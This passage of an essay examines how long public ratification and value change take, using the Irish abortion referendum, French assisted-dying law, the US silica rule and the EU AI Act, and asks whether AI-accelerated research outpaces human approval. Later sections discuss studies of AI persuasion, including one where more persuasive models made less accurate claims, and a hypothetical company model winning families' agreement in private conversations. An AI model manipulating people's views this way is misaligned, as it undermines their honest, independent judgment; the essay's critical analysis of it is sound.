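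The agency's rule on silica, a dust that scars the lungs of construction workers, shows how such a total builds up. The agency put the rule on its agenda in 1997 and sent a draft for White House review in February 2011. The review, which should normally take no more than 90 days, took two and a half years. Curtis Copeland's *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013) reports that officials at several agencies described pressure to hold back significant rules until after the 2012 election. After publishing the proposed rule in September 2013, the agency took comments, held 14 days of hearings and accepted further evidence until August 2014. It issued the final rule in March 2016.

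In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the redesign of the US formula for allocating donated kidneys. They praise the consultation but regret that it took 20 years. That figure looks too high, since the redesign began in the early 2000s and the new formula took effect in December 2014, but even a decade is a long time for people waiting for a kidney. The case also differs from ordinary rule-making because a private body runs the transplant network under a federal contract.

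### The EU AI Act: delay after the vote

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so on 14 June 2023. The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Lawyers then cleaned up the text, translators put it into the Union's 24 official languages, and both institutions voted again. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal.

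The EU's AI Act banned some practices from February 2025 but gave companies and regulators until 2 August 2026 to prepare for most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. High-risk systems built into regulated products had another year. Preparation depended on technical standards for how to comply, and the standards bodies fell behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the deadlines. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

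The postponement took eight months to pass, compared with 39 for the original act. The comparison is loose because the postponement was a much narrower text, but it suggests how much a fixed deadline can speed up the same institutions.

### The four cases side by side

The table assigns each stretch to its main use. For the United States it follows the silica rule. Lengths in months are rounded.

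| Case | Stretch | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Setting up the Assembly, from 29 July 2016 | 78 days | Staff work |
| | Assembly meetings, to 23 April 2017 | 190 days | Participants' hours |
| | Writing the report, to 29 June 2017 | 67 days | Staff work |
| | Wait for the committee's first public session, to 20 September 2017 | 83 days | Queue |
| | Committee hearings and report, to 20 December 2017 | 91 days | Participants' hours |
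| | Preparing the amendment, to 7 March 2018 | 77 days | Staff work |
| | Passage through both houses, to 28 March 2018 | 21 days | Participants' hours |
| | Referendum campaign, to 25 May 2018 | 58 days | Legal waiting period |
| | Court challenges, to signature on 18 September 2018 | 116 days | Political blocking |
| | Abortion statute, to 20 December 2018 | 93 days | Participants' hours |
| France | Convention, December 2022 to April 2023 | 4 months | Participants' hours |
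| | Wait for the government's bill, to April 2024 | 12 months | Political blocking, some staff work |
| | First bill in the Assembly, to June 2024 | 2 months | Participants' hours |
| | Election and wait for a new bill, to March 2025 | 9 months | Queue |
| | First reading in the Assembly, to May 2025 | 2 months | Participants' hours |
| | Wait for the Senate, to January 2026 | 8 months | Queue |
| | Senate rejections and further readings, to July 2026 | 6 months | Political blocking |
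| | Constitutional review and publication, to August 2026 | 1 month | Legal waiting period |
| | Decrees, expected by early 2027 | about 5 months | Staff work |
| United States | Studies and drafting, 1997 to February 2011 | 13 years | Staff work, some queueing |
| | White House review, to August 2013 | 30 months | Political blocking |
| | Comments and hearings, September 2013 to August 2014 | 11 months | Legal waiting period, participants' hours |
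| | Final rule, to March 2016 | 19 months | Staff work |
| | Delay before it took effect, to June 2016 | 3 months | Legal waiting period |
| EU | Council and Parliament positions, April 2021 to June 2023 | 26 months | Participants' hours |
| | Negotiation between them, to December 2023 | 6 months | Participants' hours |
| | Legal revision, translation and final votes, to July 2024 | 7 months | Staff work |
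| | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 20 days | Legal waiting period |
| | Preparation for most high-risk duties, to August 2026 | 24 months | Legal waiting period |
| | Postponement, to December 2027 | 16 months | Staff work |

Some of these entries are debatable. The woman who challenged the Irish referendum was using a legal right, and a reader who thinks every result should face such a challenge could count those 116 days as legal waiting. The label "participants' hours" also overstates the time participants spent on the process. It covers 45% of the Irish process, but for most of those days the participants were at home or busy with something else.

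Queues and blocking took the most time in France, staff work in the silica case, and waiting after the vote in the EU. Speeding up ratification would therefore require a different remedy in each case. For example, a tool that reads submissions quickly would have done little to speed up Falorni's bill in the Senate.

### Delays on purpose

Lawmakers create some delays deliberately. Most parliaments consider a bill in several stages, debating its principle first and its details later, which gives members more chances to find things to change. For the Irish abortion statute, the lower house began debating the principle on 4 October 2018, a committee went through the text in early November, and the full house returned to it at the end of the month. The Oireachtas' *Health (Regulation of Termination of Pregnancy) Act 2018* (2018) lists new sets of amendments on 26 and 28 November and on 3, 4 and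 5 December, almost until the final vote. A chamber in a hurry can still reduce a second reading to a formality, as the same house did when it ran three stages together in March.

Amending a constitution often takes longer. In Sweden, parliament has to adopt an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election between the votes. At least nine months must pass between the proposal reaching the chamber and the election, unless five-sixths of the constitutional committee agree to an exception. A third of parliament can also force a referendum on the pending amendment, held on election day.

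How long this takes depends mostly on how close the next election is when the proposal arrives. If a proposal arrives ten months before an election, parliament can hold the second vote within a year. If it arrives eight months before, and the committee grants no exception, the second vote has to wait for the following election, four years and eight months away. Before the September 2022 election, parliament voted to allow limits on freedom of association for groups that support terrorism. The new parliament confirmed the change in November, and it took effect in January 2023.

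The interval is meant to stop a temporary majority from rewriting the rules by which it might lose power. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), treats such delays as a way of letting passions cool. The Swedish rule also lets voters remove the members who cast the first vote before they can cast the second. No amount of calm reflection by those members could replace the election, and neither could a predicted result, for the reasons that ruled out the infallible forecaster.

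Whether voters use the opportunity is less certain. Pending amendments are rarely a major issue in Swedish campaigns, and no minority has yet forced a referendum on one. A defender could reply that the option of forcing a referendum is useful even if nobody has needed it, and that members may draft more cautiously because it exists. Both replies are reasonable but hard to test.

The French law uses the same idea. Once a doctor has approved a request, the patient must reflect for at least two days before confirming it. If more than three months pass, the doctor must check again that the choice is free and informed, according to Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026). The waiting period guards against haste, and the later check guards against relying on an outdated decision. Public procedures almost never include a later check. For example, nobody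 asked the members of the French convention in 2026 whether they still agreed with what they had voted for in 2023.

### Is most of the delay just waste?

The main objection to claim (2) is that deliberation takes up only a small part of the time these procedures last. If deliberation is what makes a decision legitimate, then most of the delay is idle time that a better-run state could remove. The Irish Assembly's 80 hours amount to two ordinary working weeks, in a process that lasted 125 weeks. The French convention's 27 days are 2% of the time between its first meeting and a published law. The silica rule took more than 18 years, including 14 days of hearings.

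In an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, a language model drafted common statements for small groups, and each round on one question took about 15 minutes. Comparing this with the kidney case sharpens the contrast but is unfair, because the groups made no binding decisions and could skip everything that surrounds a real one. The objection does not depend on this comparison.

The Irish dates give a rough estimate of how much time could be saved. Removing the summer queue would have saved 83 days, and if better tools had cut the staff work from 222 days to 22, that would have saved another 200. The Assembly could have held its five weekends a fortnight apart and finished in 58 days instead of 190. With these changes, the process would have taken 459 days, or about 15 months, with the same hearings, votes and access to the courts. Fortnightly weekends would have been hard on members with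 small children, and the staff would have had to find experts much faster. Still, roughly half the time looks removable, even though this was already one of the faster cases. The French process and the silica rule would probably shorten by more, provided that somebody could also overcome the blocking.

The objection is wrong to treat the time when the Assembly was not sitting as idle, because the public could deliberate then too. The Assembly's 99 members sat for 80 hours each, which comes to fewer than 8,000 hours in total. About 2.15 million people voted in the referendum, and if each of them spent two hours reading, arguing or worrying about it, they put in more than four million hours. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, argues that the Assembly gained political force only when the public ratified its recommendations. If he is right, the deliberation that mattered most took place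 during weeks that the objection treats as idle.

Waiting also gives outsiders time to act, as the Irish campaign clearly shows. Volunteers and reporters were tracking online advertisements about the referendum, some of them bought from abroad. On 8 May Facebook stopped accepting referendum advertisements from outside Ireland, and the next day Google stopped accepting any. If the government had chosen the 30-day legal minimum, Ireland could have voted on 27 April, before either decision. The majority was large, and no one can say whether an earlier vote would have changed the result, but it might have changed how many people on the losing side believed the result was fair.

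The delay gave French voters the chance to elect a new National Assembly between the government's bill and Falorni's, a chance that Sweden guarantees by law. The new Assembly passed the law four times. Opponents had three years to organise, and they held rallies, lobbied senators and took the text to the Constitutional Council. They did not change their minds, and Atlasinfo quotes Tugdual Derville, of the campaign group Alliance Vita, saying that a vote does not make the law just. He is right, but he would find it hard to claim that his side had no chance to make its case.

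The delay that brings these benefits also does harm, often to people other than those who wanted more time. While Ireland deliberated, about 3,000 women a year gave Irish addresses at abortion clinics in England and Wales. Some French patients who would have qualified for assisted dying died in the way they had hoped to avoid. Extra time is also most useful early on. A campaign group needs weeks to organise and a reporter may need months to trace the funding, but it is hard to name anything critics of the silica rule could do in the eighteenth year that they could not have done in the third.

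So the objection holds for most of the years that public procedures take, but not for some of the months. A contested national question still takes at least the weeks that opponents, reporters and voters need, even when the staff work is instant and the agenda is clear. If there must be an election between two votes, the procedure takes at least most of a year, and legislators who want to go faster have to argue that their question does not need an election.

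Fifty proposals can go through the same 58-day waiting period as easily as one, so a legal waiting period delays each decision without necessarily reducing how many can be made. But the people who make the wait worthwhile, such as reporters, have to divide their time among the proposals. Irish reporters had one referendum to cover in May 2018, and with fifty they would have had about a day for each.

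## How fast people change their values and accept new norms

In 1983, about 67% of Irish voters approved the constitutional article on abortion, and in 2018 about 66% voted to remove it. People changed their minds without an agenda or deadline, so nobody can date that change the way they can date the formal steps of the repeal. Even if AI greatly shortened the formal steps, the informal part of ratification, in which people come to accept a rule and expect each other to follow it, might still take decades. Estimates of how long a society needs to rethink its values differ enormously.

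### From 10,000 years to a few months

In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the philosopher Will MacAskill described the long reflection as a period after humanity has reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing and before it settles other stars. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. MacAskill based this number on how much time humanity could spare. Humanity may last for billions of years, and 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of one billion. In another interview that year, he suggested a million years. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years" (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

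By 2026, estimates of how long reflection would take had shrunk. The research group Forethought uses the term *viatopia* for a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody knows yet what that future is. Its article on viatopia suggests that, with superintelligent help, the reflective process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". According to *For A Deep Reflection*, AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take timescales of weeks or months seriously.

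Access to advanced AI doesn't by itself explain the drop, because MacAskill's 2018 version already assumed "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". The bigger difference is who does the reflecting. In 2018 it was 10 billion people, and in the newer versions AI systems do most of the work. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* says reflection might take thousands of years if human decision-makers want to go through the whole process themselves and won't defer to AI advisers, or it might be over in months. The long and short figures are not measurements, and they mostly describe different activities.

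The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could put off major changes to the world for centuries. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be too hard to reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. If he is right, people's values will keep changing during any reflection, whether or not it has reached a conclusion.

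### Learning and becoming

In November 2026 Torges replied to the short estimates by dividing reflection into *learning*, which is forming more accurate beliefs about facts, and *becoming*, which is changing what one values and how one decides. He thinks AI can speed up learning enormously, because it can produce arguments and evidence in parallel, but can do much less to speed up becoming.

People could defer to an AI system's findings at once, or they could try to understand them, which would take longer, though less time than it would without the system's help. Torges expects deference to become normal because he thinks the systems will keep turning out to be right and people who defer quickly will do better than those who don't. He adds that this wouldn't be very strange, since most people already take most of what they know on authority.

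Torges thinks that only engagement, experience and practice change a person's values, and that these run "on the timescale of a human life". He imagines several reports that simulations of his wiser self might give him about what he would value. If he reflected more, he would want to maximise a particular crystalline structure. If he meditated more, he would see the world as perfect as it is. If he became a more whole person, he would give up his thirst for revenge. All of these reports might be true, and he would still not care about crystals and would still want revenge. The reports also differ, and he sees no privileged way to choose among the imagined processes that produced them. The philosopher Herman Cappelen makes a similar claim in his lecture *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?* (2026), where he says that taking a view as one's own is "structurally not something anyone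 else can do for you".

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts to discover, might reply that changing one's values is then a matter of learning rather than becoming. Torges partly agrees, since AI could help find such facts if they exist. But people would still have to care about them, and some of the facts might seem alien or abhorrent at first. He thinks people would need either a deep grasp of the facts or a cultivated wish to act on them, and could refuse both. AI systems could therefore encourage the change, as a mentor, coach, friend or artist can, but could not carry it out.

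Torges also considers an AI system that simply predicts what he will choose. The prediction has to remain true after he hears it, so either it tells him what he would have done anyway or it causes the choice, in which case the system has decided for him. He concludes that neither speeds up his own reflection. This seems hasty. Someone who has agonised for a month over leaving her job may hear from an old friend that she obviously decided weeks ago, recognise that this is true, and reach the same decision a month sooner than she would have alone.

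A larger gap in the argument is that Torges offers no data for his claim that becoming takes a human lifetime. He argues well that it needs the person's own participation, which is enough to give it some minimum length. But something can require your own participation and still be quick, such as swallowing a pill, so the lifetime claim needs separate support.

### The daughter and the convert

Much of an apparent change in values can be learning. Suppose a daughter believes that her mother, who lives in a nursing home, should always hear the truth. An AI system then shows her the home's records. Each morning that a carer told the truth, her mother wept for an hour and had forgotten by lunch. The daughter now accepts that carers may lie to her mother out of kindness. She has changed her mind about the rule in an evening, but perhaps none of her values have changed. She always wanted her mother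 to suffer less, and had wrongly assumed that the truth would help in the long run.

Another daughter thinks that deceiving her mother wrongs her, even if it calms her and she never finds out. The records won't change this daughter's mind, because she disputes none of them. She might come to see the matter differently after sitting with her mother through several bad mornings, or perhaps just one, and an AI system can't do that for her. Learning is different from becoming, but people cannot always tell which they have done. If she does change her mind, even she will find it hard to say whether she has learned what the distress is like or has come to care about it more.

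A man who watches a film about slaughterhouses one evening may wake up unwilling to eat meat. The change is his own, even though it took only a night. Religious converts often describe similarly sudden changes. William James's *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) reports the psychologist Edwin Starbuck's figures for a hundred converts who were evangelical church members. Of these, 93% of the women and 77% of the men admitted to some backsliding, but only 6% had relapsed from the faith itself. The figures suggest that sudden changes can last, but because the sample consisted of church members, it was unlikely to include converts who had soon left for good.

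James thought that many sudden conversions finish a long unconscious process. Torges could say the same about the man and the film. This may well be true of some people, but if every quick change counts as the visible end of a slow one, no case could show that becoming is quick.

A person who changes their values overnight still has to wait to find out whether the change will last. If a man suddenly gives up meat, his wife will probably wait a month before she stops buying chicken. Similarly, a public that adopts a new norm needs to see people keep to it when it is inconvenient, and no adviser can supply a month of such evidence in a week. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects on similar grounds to long reflection without action. He argues that mistakes accumulate in any chain of reasoning that people don't check by trying things, and he thinks this is as true of morality as of anything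 else.

### Most adults keep the views they have

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested how often adults make lasting changes to their views. They used panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, in which interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times, two years apart. The panels ran from 2006 to 2014 and covered 183 attitudes and behaviours.

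People often give a different answer the second time, but that may mean little. They may have a settled view and answer a bit above or below it depending on the day. Kiley and Vaisey separated this from lasting change by asking how well the first two answers predict the third:

third answer ≈ *c* + *b* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

If people have settled views with some noise around them, the first answer predicts later answers as well as the second does, and *φ* is about one half. If people update their views, the second answer contains information that the first lacks, and *φ* is closer to one. For most items, the data fitted settled views better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour and on high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

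When adults rarely change their minds, a society's views change mainly because older people die and younger people take their place. This is slow. Suppose that 30% of adults support a practice, 70% of those now coming of age support it, nobody ever changes his mind, and 1.5% of the adult population turns over each year. Support then rises by 0.015 × 40 = 0.6 points a year and reaches half after about 33 years. (It would be somewhat faster if the people dying were more opposed than average.)

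Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011, or 1.7 points a year, almost three times the pace in the invented example. Support reached 60% in May 2015, just before the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Some of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones, but Dawn Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, attributed most of it to people changing their minds. So large numbers of adults can revise a deeply held moral view within a generation.

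Even support for same-sex marriage in the US, a famously fast case, took fifteen years to grow from the level in Gallup's first poll to a majority, and the issue was almost always in the news during that time. This matters for claim (2) because Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change mostly on high-profile issues, and only a limited number of issues can be high-profile in a country at once. Support can also fall. Among Republicans, it reached 55% in 2021 but was down to 41% by 2025, ten years after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide.

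It is also hard to say how much of this shift was a change in values. During these years, many Americans learned that a cousin or a colleague was gay, and that the marriages they had worried about were similar to other marriages. Learning these facts could have changed their opinions without changing their values. A survey that asks whether someone supports same-sex marriage doesn't record whether she has new beliefs or new values.

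### A weekend, or ten minutes

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to deliberate, and then survey them again. Participants read balanced briefings, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters met at a hotel near Dallas for one such poll, *America in One Room*, and spent a long weekend on five subjects, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same survey questions at home.

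*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports very large changes of opinion over a weekend of deliberation. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go back to their home countries before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less enthusiastic about the more expensive proposals. This is the best evidence that ordinary people can change their stated opinions on a bitterly contested question in four days, without any AI.

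In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that about a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. They attribute this to greater civic engagement. That is an impressive result for one weekend, but it mainly shows that people who deliberate keep paying attention to politics. It does not prove that a forty-point swing on immigration lasted through the following year and an election campaign.

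A shorter experiment is stronger evidence against Torges's argument. For *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to the doors of voters in Miami, 501 of whom took part in the study. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked some voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Other voters had a conversation about recycling. The first group became warmer towards transgender people, by more than Americans' attitudes to gay people had improved on average between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months. The canvassers used hardly any facts. Even in such a short conversation, they could draw on the voters' own experience, which is close to what Torges says becoming requires.

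AI systems can now hold such conversations with millions of people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. This is learning in Torges's sense, because whether a conspiracy happened is a question of fact, and the model reduced belief by giving people specific counter-evidence.

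Political opinions are closer to values. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The conversations usually lasted less than ten minutes, and between 36% and 42% of their immediate effect on opinions remained a month later. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

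Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with professionals in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important because they are behavior, whereas critics of earlier persuasion studies could object that people give up nothing by changing a survey answer. But donating once after a conversation is still very different from keeping to a norm for years.

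### Opinion, expectation and conduct

Norm uptake is the process by which a rule comes to shape what people do and what they expect of each other. Behavior, expectations and private opinions can change independently.

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) measured perceived norms and personal attitudes separately in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*. In an experiment before the ruling of June 2015, they told some participants that a favourable decision was likely, and both the perceived norm and personal attitudes shifted. In a separate study, they surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. After the ruling, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change.

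This is encouraging for anyone who wants fast uptake. If the council passes its rule on AI carers, families may conclude within weeks that most other families accept it, and many will go along with it without changing their own views. The formal decision would then shorten the informal part of ratification. But the families' belief about each other might be false, because they would be inferring it from the council's vote.

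Sometimes people misjudge in the other direction, and a norm persists because they do not know how few of their neighbours believe in it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most of them privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, and most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, against 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, against about 6% in the other. Most of the men already held the value, and learning that others shared it was enough to change what some of them did. AI could plausibly find and publish many such figures, so this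 is the case where it could do most to speed up the adoption of new norms.

People can change their conduct without privately approving of the change or being persuaded of it. In 1955, about 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right. Parliament ordered it anyway, and everyone changed sides one morning in September 1967. But few people care which side they drive on as long as others do the same. By contrast, a carer who thinks it wrong to lie to the dying has a reason to break a care home's rule requiring such lies whenever nobody is listening.

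How a rule is introduced may also affect whether people accept it. Eugene Ofosu, Michelle Chambers and colleagues (2019), in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, used about a million responses to an online test. Bias against gay people was already falling, and it fell roughly twice as fast in a state after that state legalised same-sex marriage. In the states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court's ruling, bias rose afterwards. The study cannot establish that people accept a rule they have chosen and resent one from outside, because the states that held out were different to begin with, the respondents were volunteers, and many of the other states had also got same-sex marriage from a court. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that attitudes will follow a decision regardless of who makes it.

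### How much of "becoming" has evidence behind it

Only argument supports the claims that nobody adopts a value by being told they would adopt it and that no procedure for idealising a person's values is privileged. Both claims seem right, at least for people who are not moral realists, and experiments are the wrong tool for testing them. Empirical evidence does support the claim that most adults rarely change their views permanently, but it comes from one country and predates today's AI systems.

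The claim that people take about a lifetime to change their values has the weakest support. The Miami voters and the overnight converts count against it. The panel studies don't establish it, because they record how often people change, not how long a change takes once something prompts it, and someone who has kept the same view for thirty years may never have heard a good reason to drop it.

Some writers rely on history instead. Wei Dai, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that humans are bad at philosophy, driven by status and easy to manipulate, and that fixing this will take a very long process. He is hopeful because people have made some progress over a very long time. Toby Ord, who wrote about the long reflection in *The Precipice*, agrees in a reply on the same page, and says that a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion has brought dramatic moral improvement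 over thousands of years. The improvement is real, but Dai says that it happened "mysteriously", and if nobody knows why it happened, nobody can tell whether it had to take that long. Few people could read for most of that time, which may have slowed it.

Claim (2) is therefore true in a modest form for the informal part of ratification. People have to accept new norms for themselves, and others have to see that they mean it. This might take months where people already hold the underlying values and more than a decade where they do not, even if the issue is constantly in the news. The deepest changes could take a lifetime per question, but the evidence does not show that they must.

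### Agreement on demand

Suppose the company that sells the AI carer has a language model talk to each of the home's 200 families for ten minutes. Half the families accept the rule on lying before the conversations, and 80% accept it afterwards. The home publishes the figure, and the families then expect one another to go along with the rule and do so themselves. By the definition above, this is norm uptake within an afternoon.

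Whether the families' agreement is also ratification depends on how the model won it. One test is to imagine that the company had preferred the opposite rule, that carers must always tell the truth, and had the same model argue for it. If 80% would have agreed to that rule too, their agreement shows little more than which rule the company wanted. If the model could have persuaded them to accept only one of the rules, because the records of the residents' distress really favour it, their agreement means much more. Human campaigners would often fail this test too, but Irish voters in 2018 heard two opposing campaigns, each with good reason to expose the other's mistakes, while each family in the home heard only the model, in private.

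The families can't easily run the test themselves. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines someone trying to find the prime factors of a very large number. A stranger gives him a useful hint, which he checks and finds correct. The stranger then hypnotises him into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and he thanks the stranger for the information, accepting the hypnosis as help just as he accepted the hint. Dai counts flattery and plausible-sounding philosophical arguments among the things that most easily mislead people, and a language model can produce any amount of both.

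Fast persuasion could also damage the slower kind of acceptance. People learn what their neighbours will tolerate partly by listening to them. If a family knows that a company's model has talked to everyone in the building, it has less reason to believe that what the neighbours say is their own view, even when it is. No study has yet shown this, but it would follow from how people in the Supreme Court and Riyadh studies inferred the norm from signs of other people's opinions.

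A simple precaution is to ask the families again later. In the British experiments, about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the 30-point gain would shrink to about 12 points, leaving support at 62%. A home that polled families only on the evening of the conversations would report a settled norm, even though more than a third of them would still object a month later.

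## The growing gap between available and ratified answers

Asking the families again after a month is easy when the home has one rule to ask about, but harder if research has produced three more by then. Claim (3) is that AI shortens research much more than it shortens the human steps of ratification, and claim (4) is that the ratification gap therefore grows. Both claims are about rates, so it helps to put numbers on them, even invented ones, before looking at measurements.

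### A missile crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the ideas and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty former colonies would have become independent and written constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

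A tenfold acceleration of technological progress would cause trouble because people would not think or learn ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this asymmetric acceleration because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, on current trends, would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched human effort. They think a century of technological progress in under ten years is likely. Their estimate is based on research effort, though, and a lot of effort on a question that nobody knows how to answer may not produce much.

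The missile crisis is a vivid example but not a very close one. Kennedy and a few advisers made the decisions, largely in secret and without public ratification. The crisis shows how haste can make a decision worse, which is a different problem from public approval falling behind research.

The paper's list of the century's political and philosophical developments contains a better example, because it includes both new theories of justice and the uptake of universal human rights. Faster philosophers could have written the theories sooner, but uptake requires millions of people to change what they expect of each other. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975, and fifty years later most people have not acted on it. In the compressed history it would have come out in 1930, and the public would have had only five years to act on it by the end of the decade.

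### Speeding up half of a process

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes *S* times faster, where

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that ratifying a question takes 24 months, that half of this is staff work, and that AI does the staff work ten times faster. (These figures, and all the research and ratification figures that follow from them, are illustrative.) Then *p* is 0.5, *s* is 10, and *S* is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The staff work shrinks from 12 months to 1.2, the other 12 months don't change, and the whole process takes 13.2 months. A further tenfold improvement in the AI would save only about another month. Even if the staff work took no time, the process would still take 12 months.

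In some procedures, staff work takes up less than half the time. It took up about a quarter of the 874 days of the Irish abortion process, so doing it ten times faster would have made the whole process only 1.3 times faster. The process for the American silica rule was mostly staff work and would have sped up much more.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to organisations, starting with the company itself. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review of the code became a new bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Outside the company, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and patching them replaced finding them as the slow part of cyber defence.

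Claim (4) predicts backlogs like these, but a company has a remedy that a public may lack. Anthropic now has Claude review code too, which makes sense because the company mainly wants to know whether the code works and whether engineers can build on it. Similarly, the owners of a vulnerable program rarely disagree about whether to fix it. If a council had an AI system review the rule on lying, it would learn whether the rule was consistent and well drafted, but it would still need the families' approval. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in politics, writing that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

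### Eight questions at a time

John Little, who studied queues, proved in 1961 that in any system that has settled into a steady pattern

items in process = throughput × latency

where all three are long-run averages. A parliament that has eight questions in process and takes two years over each will ratify 8/2 = 4 a year. If AI cuts the time to 13.2 months, or 1.1 years, and the parliament still handles eight at once, it will ratify 8/1.1, or about 7.3 a year.

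Suppose that research used to produce four answers a year that needed ratification, few enough that none piled up, and that with AI it produces 40. The gap then grows by 40 − 7.3, or about 33 answers a year, and reaches about 330 after ten years. If the parliament took these in order at 7.3 a year, the last would wait another 45 years. The 13.2 months count only from the day the parliament takes up a question, so the full latency, from first proposal to ratification, would become much longer than before anyone used AI.

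The parliament could open more tracks. Six committees, each with eight questions in process, could ratify almost 44 a year, which is enough to keep up. But each question would still take 13.2 months, so a widow who needed the answer this spring would be no better off. The six committees would also compete for the same public attention.

Even the rise from 4 to 7.3 ratified answers a year depends on how many questions the public can follow at once. In the original process, each question spends half its time with the staff, so on average four of the eight are before the public. After the speed-up, a question spends only 1.2 of its 13.2 months with the staff, so about 7.3 of the eight are before the public at any time. If people can follow only four at once, the parliament will still ratify only four a year, even though AI has shortened each procedure.

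| Illustrative case | Answers needing ratification, per year | Questions before the public at once | Months per question once taken up | Ratified per year | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| AI speeds up research and staff work | 40 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 7.3 | about 33 |
| The same, but the public can follow only four questions | 40 | 4 | 13.2 | 4 | 36 |
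| The same, with six tracks and enough attention for all of them | 40 | 40 | 13.2 | 40 | 0 |

Public attention is less of a limit for local questions. Families at one nursing home can argue about lying while another town argues about its school, without distracting each other much. Thousands of such questions could be debated at once. A rule for an AI model that talks to hundreds of millions of people concerns all of them, so questions about what widely used AI systems should value are among the hardest to divide among separate groups.

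### What the laboratories measured

The tenfold increase in research is the most important invented number here, because claim (4) depends on an increase of roughly that size. In September 2026, two companies published figures on how much of their research AI does.

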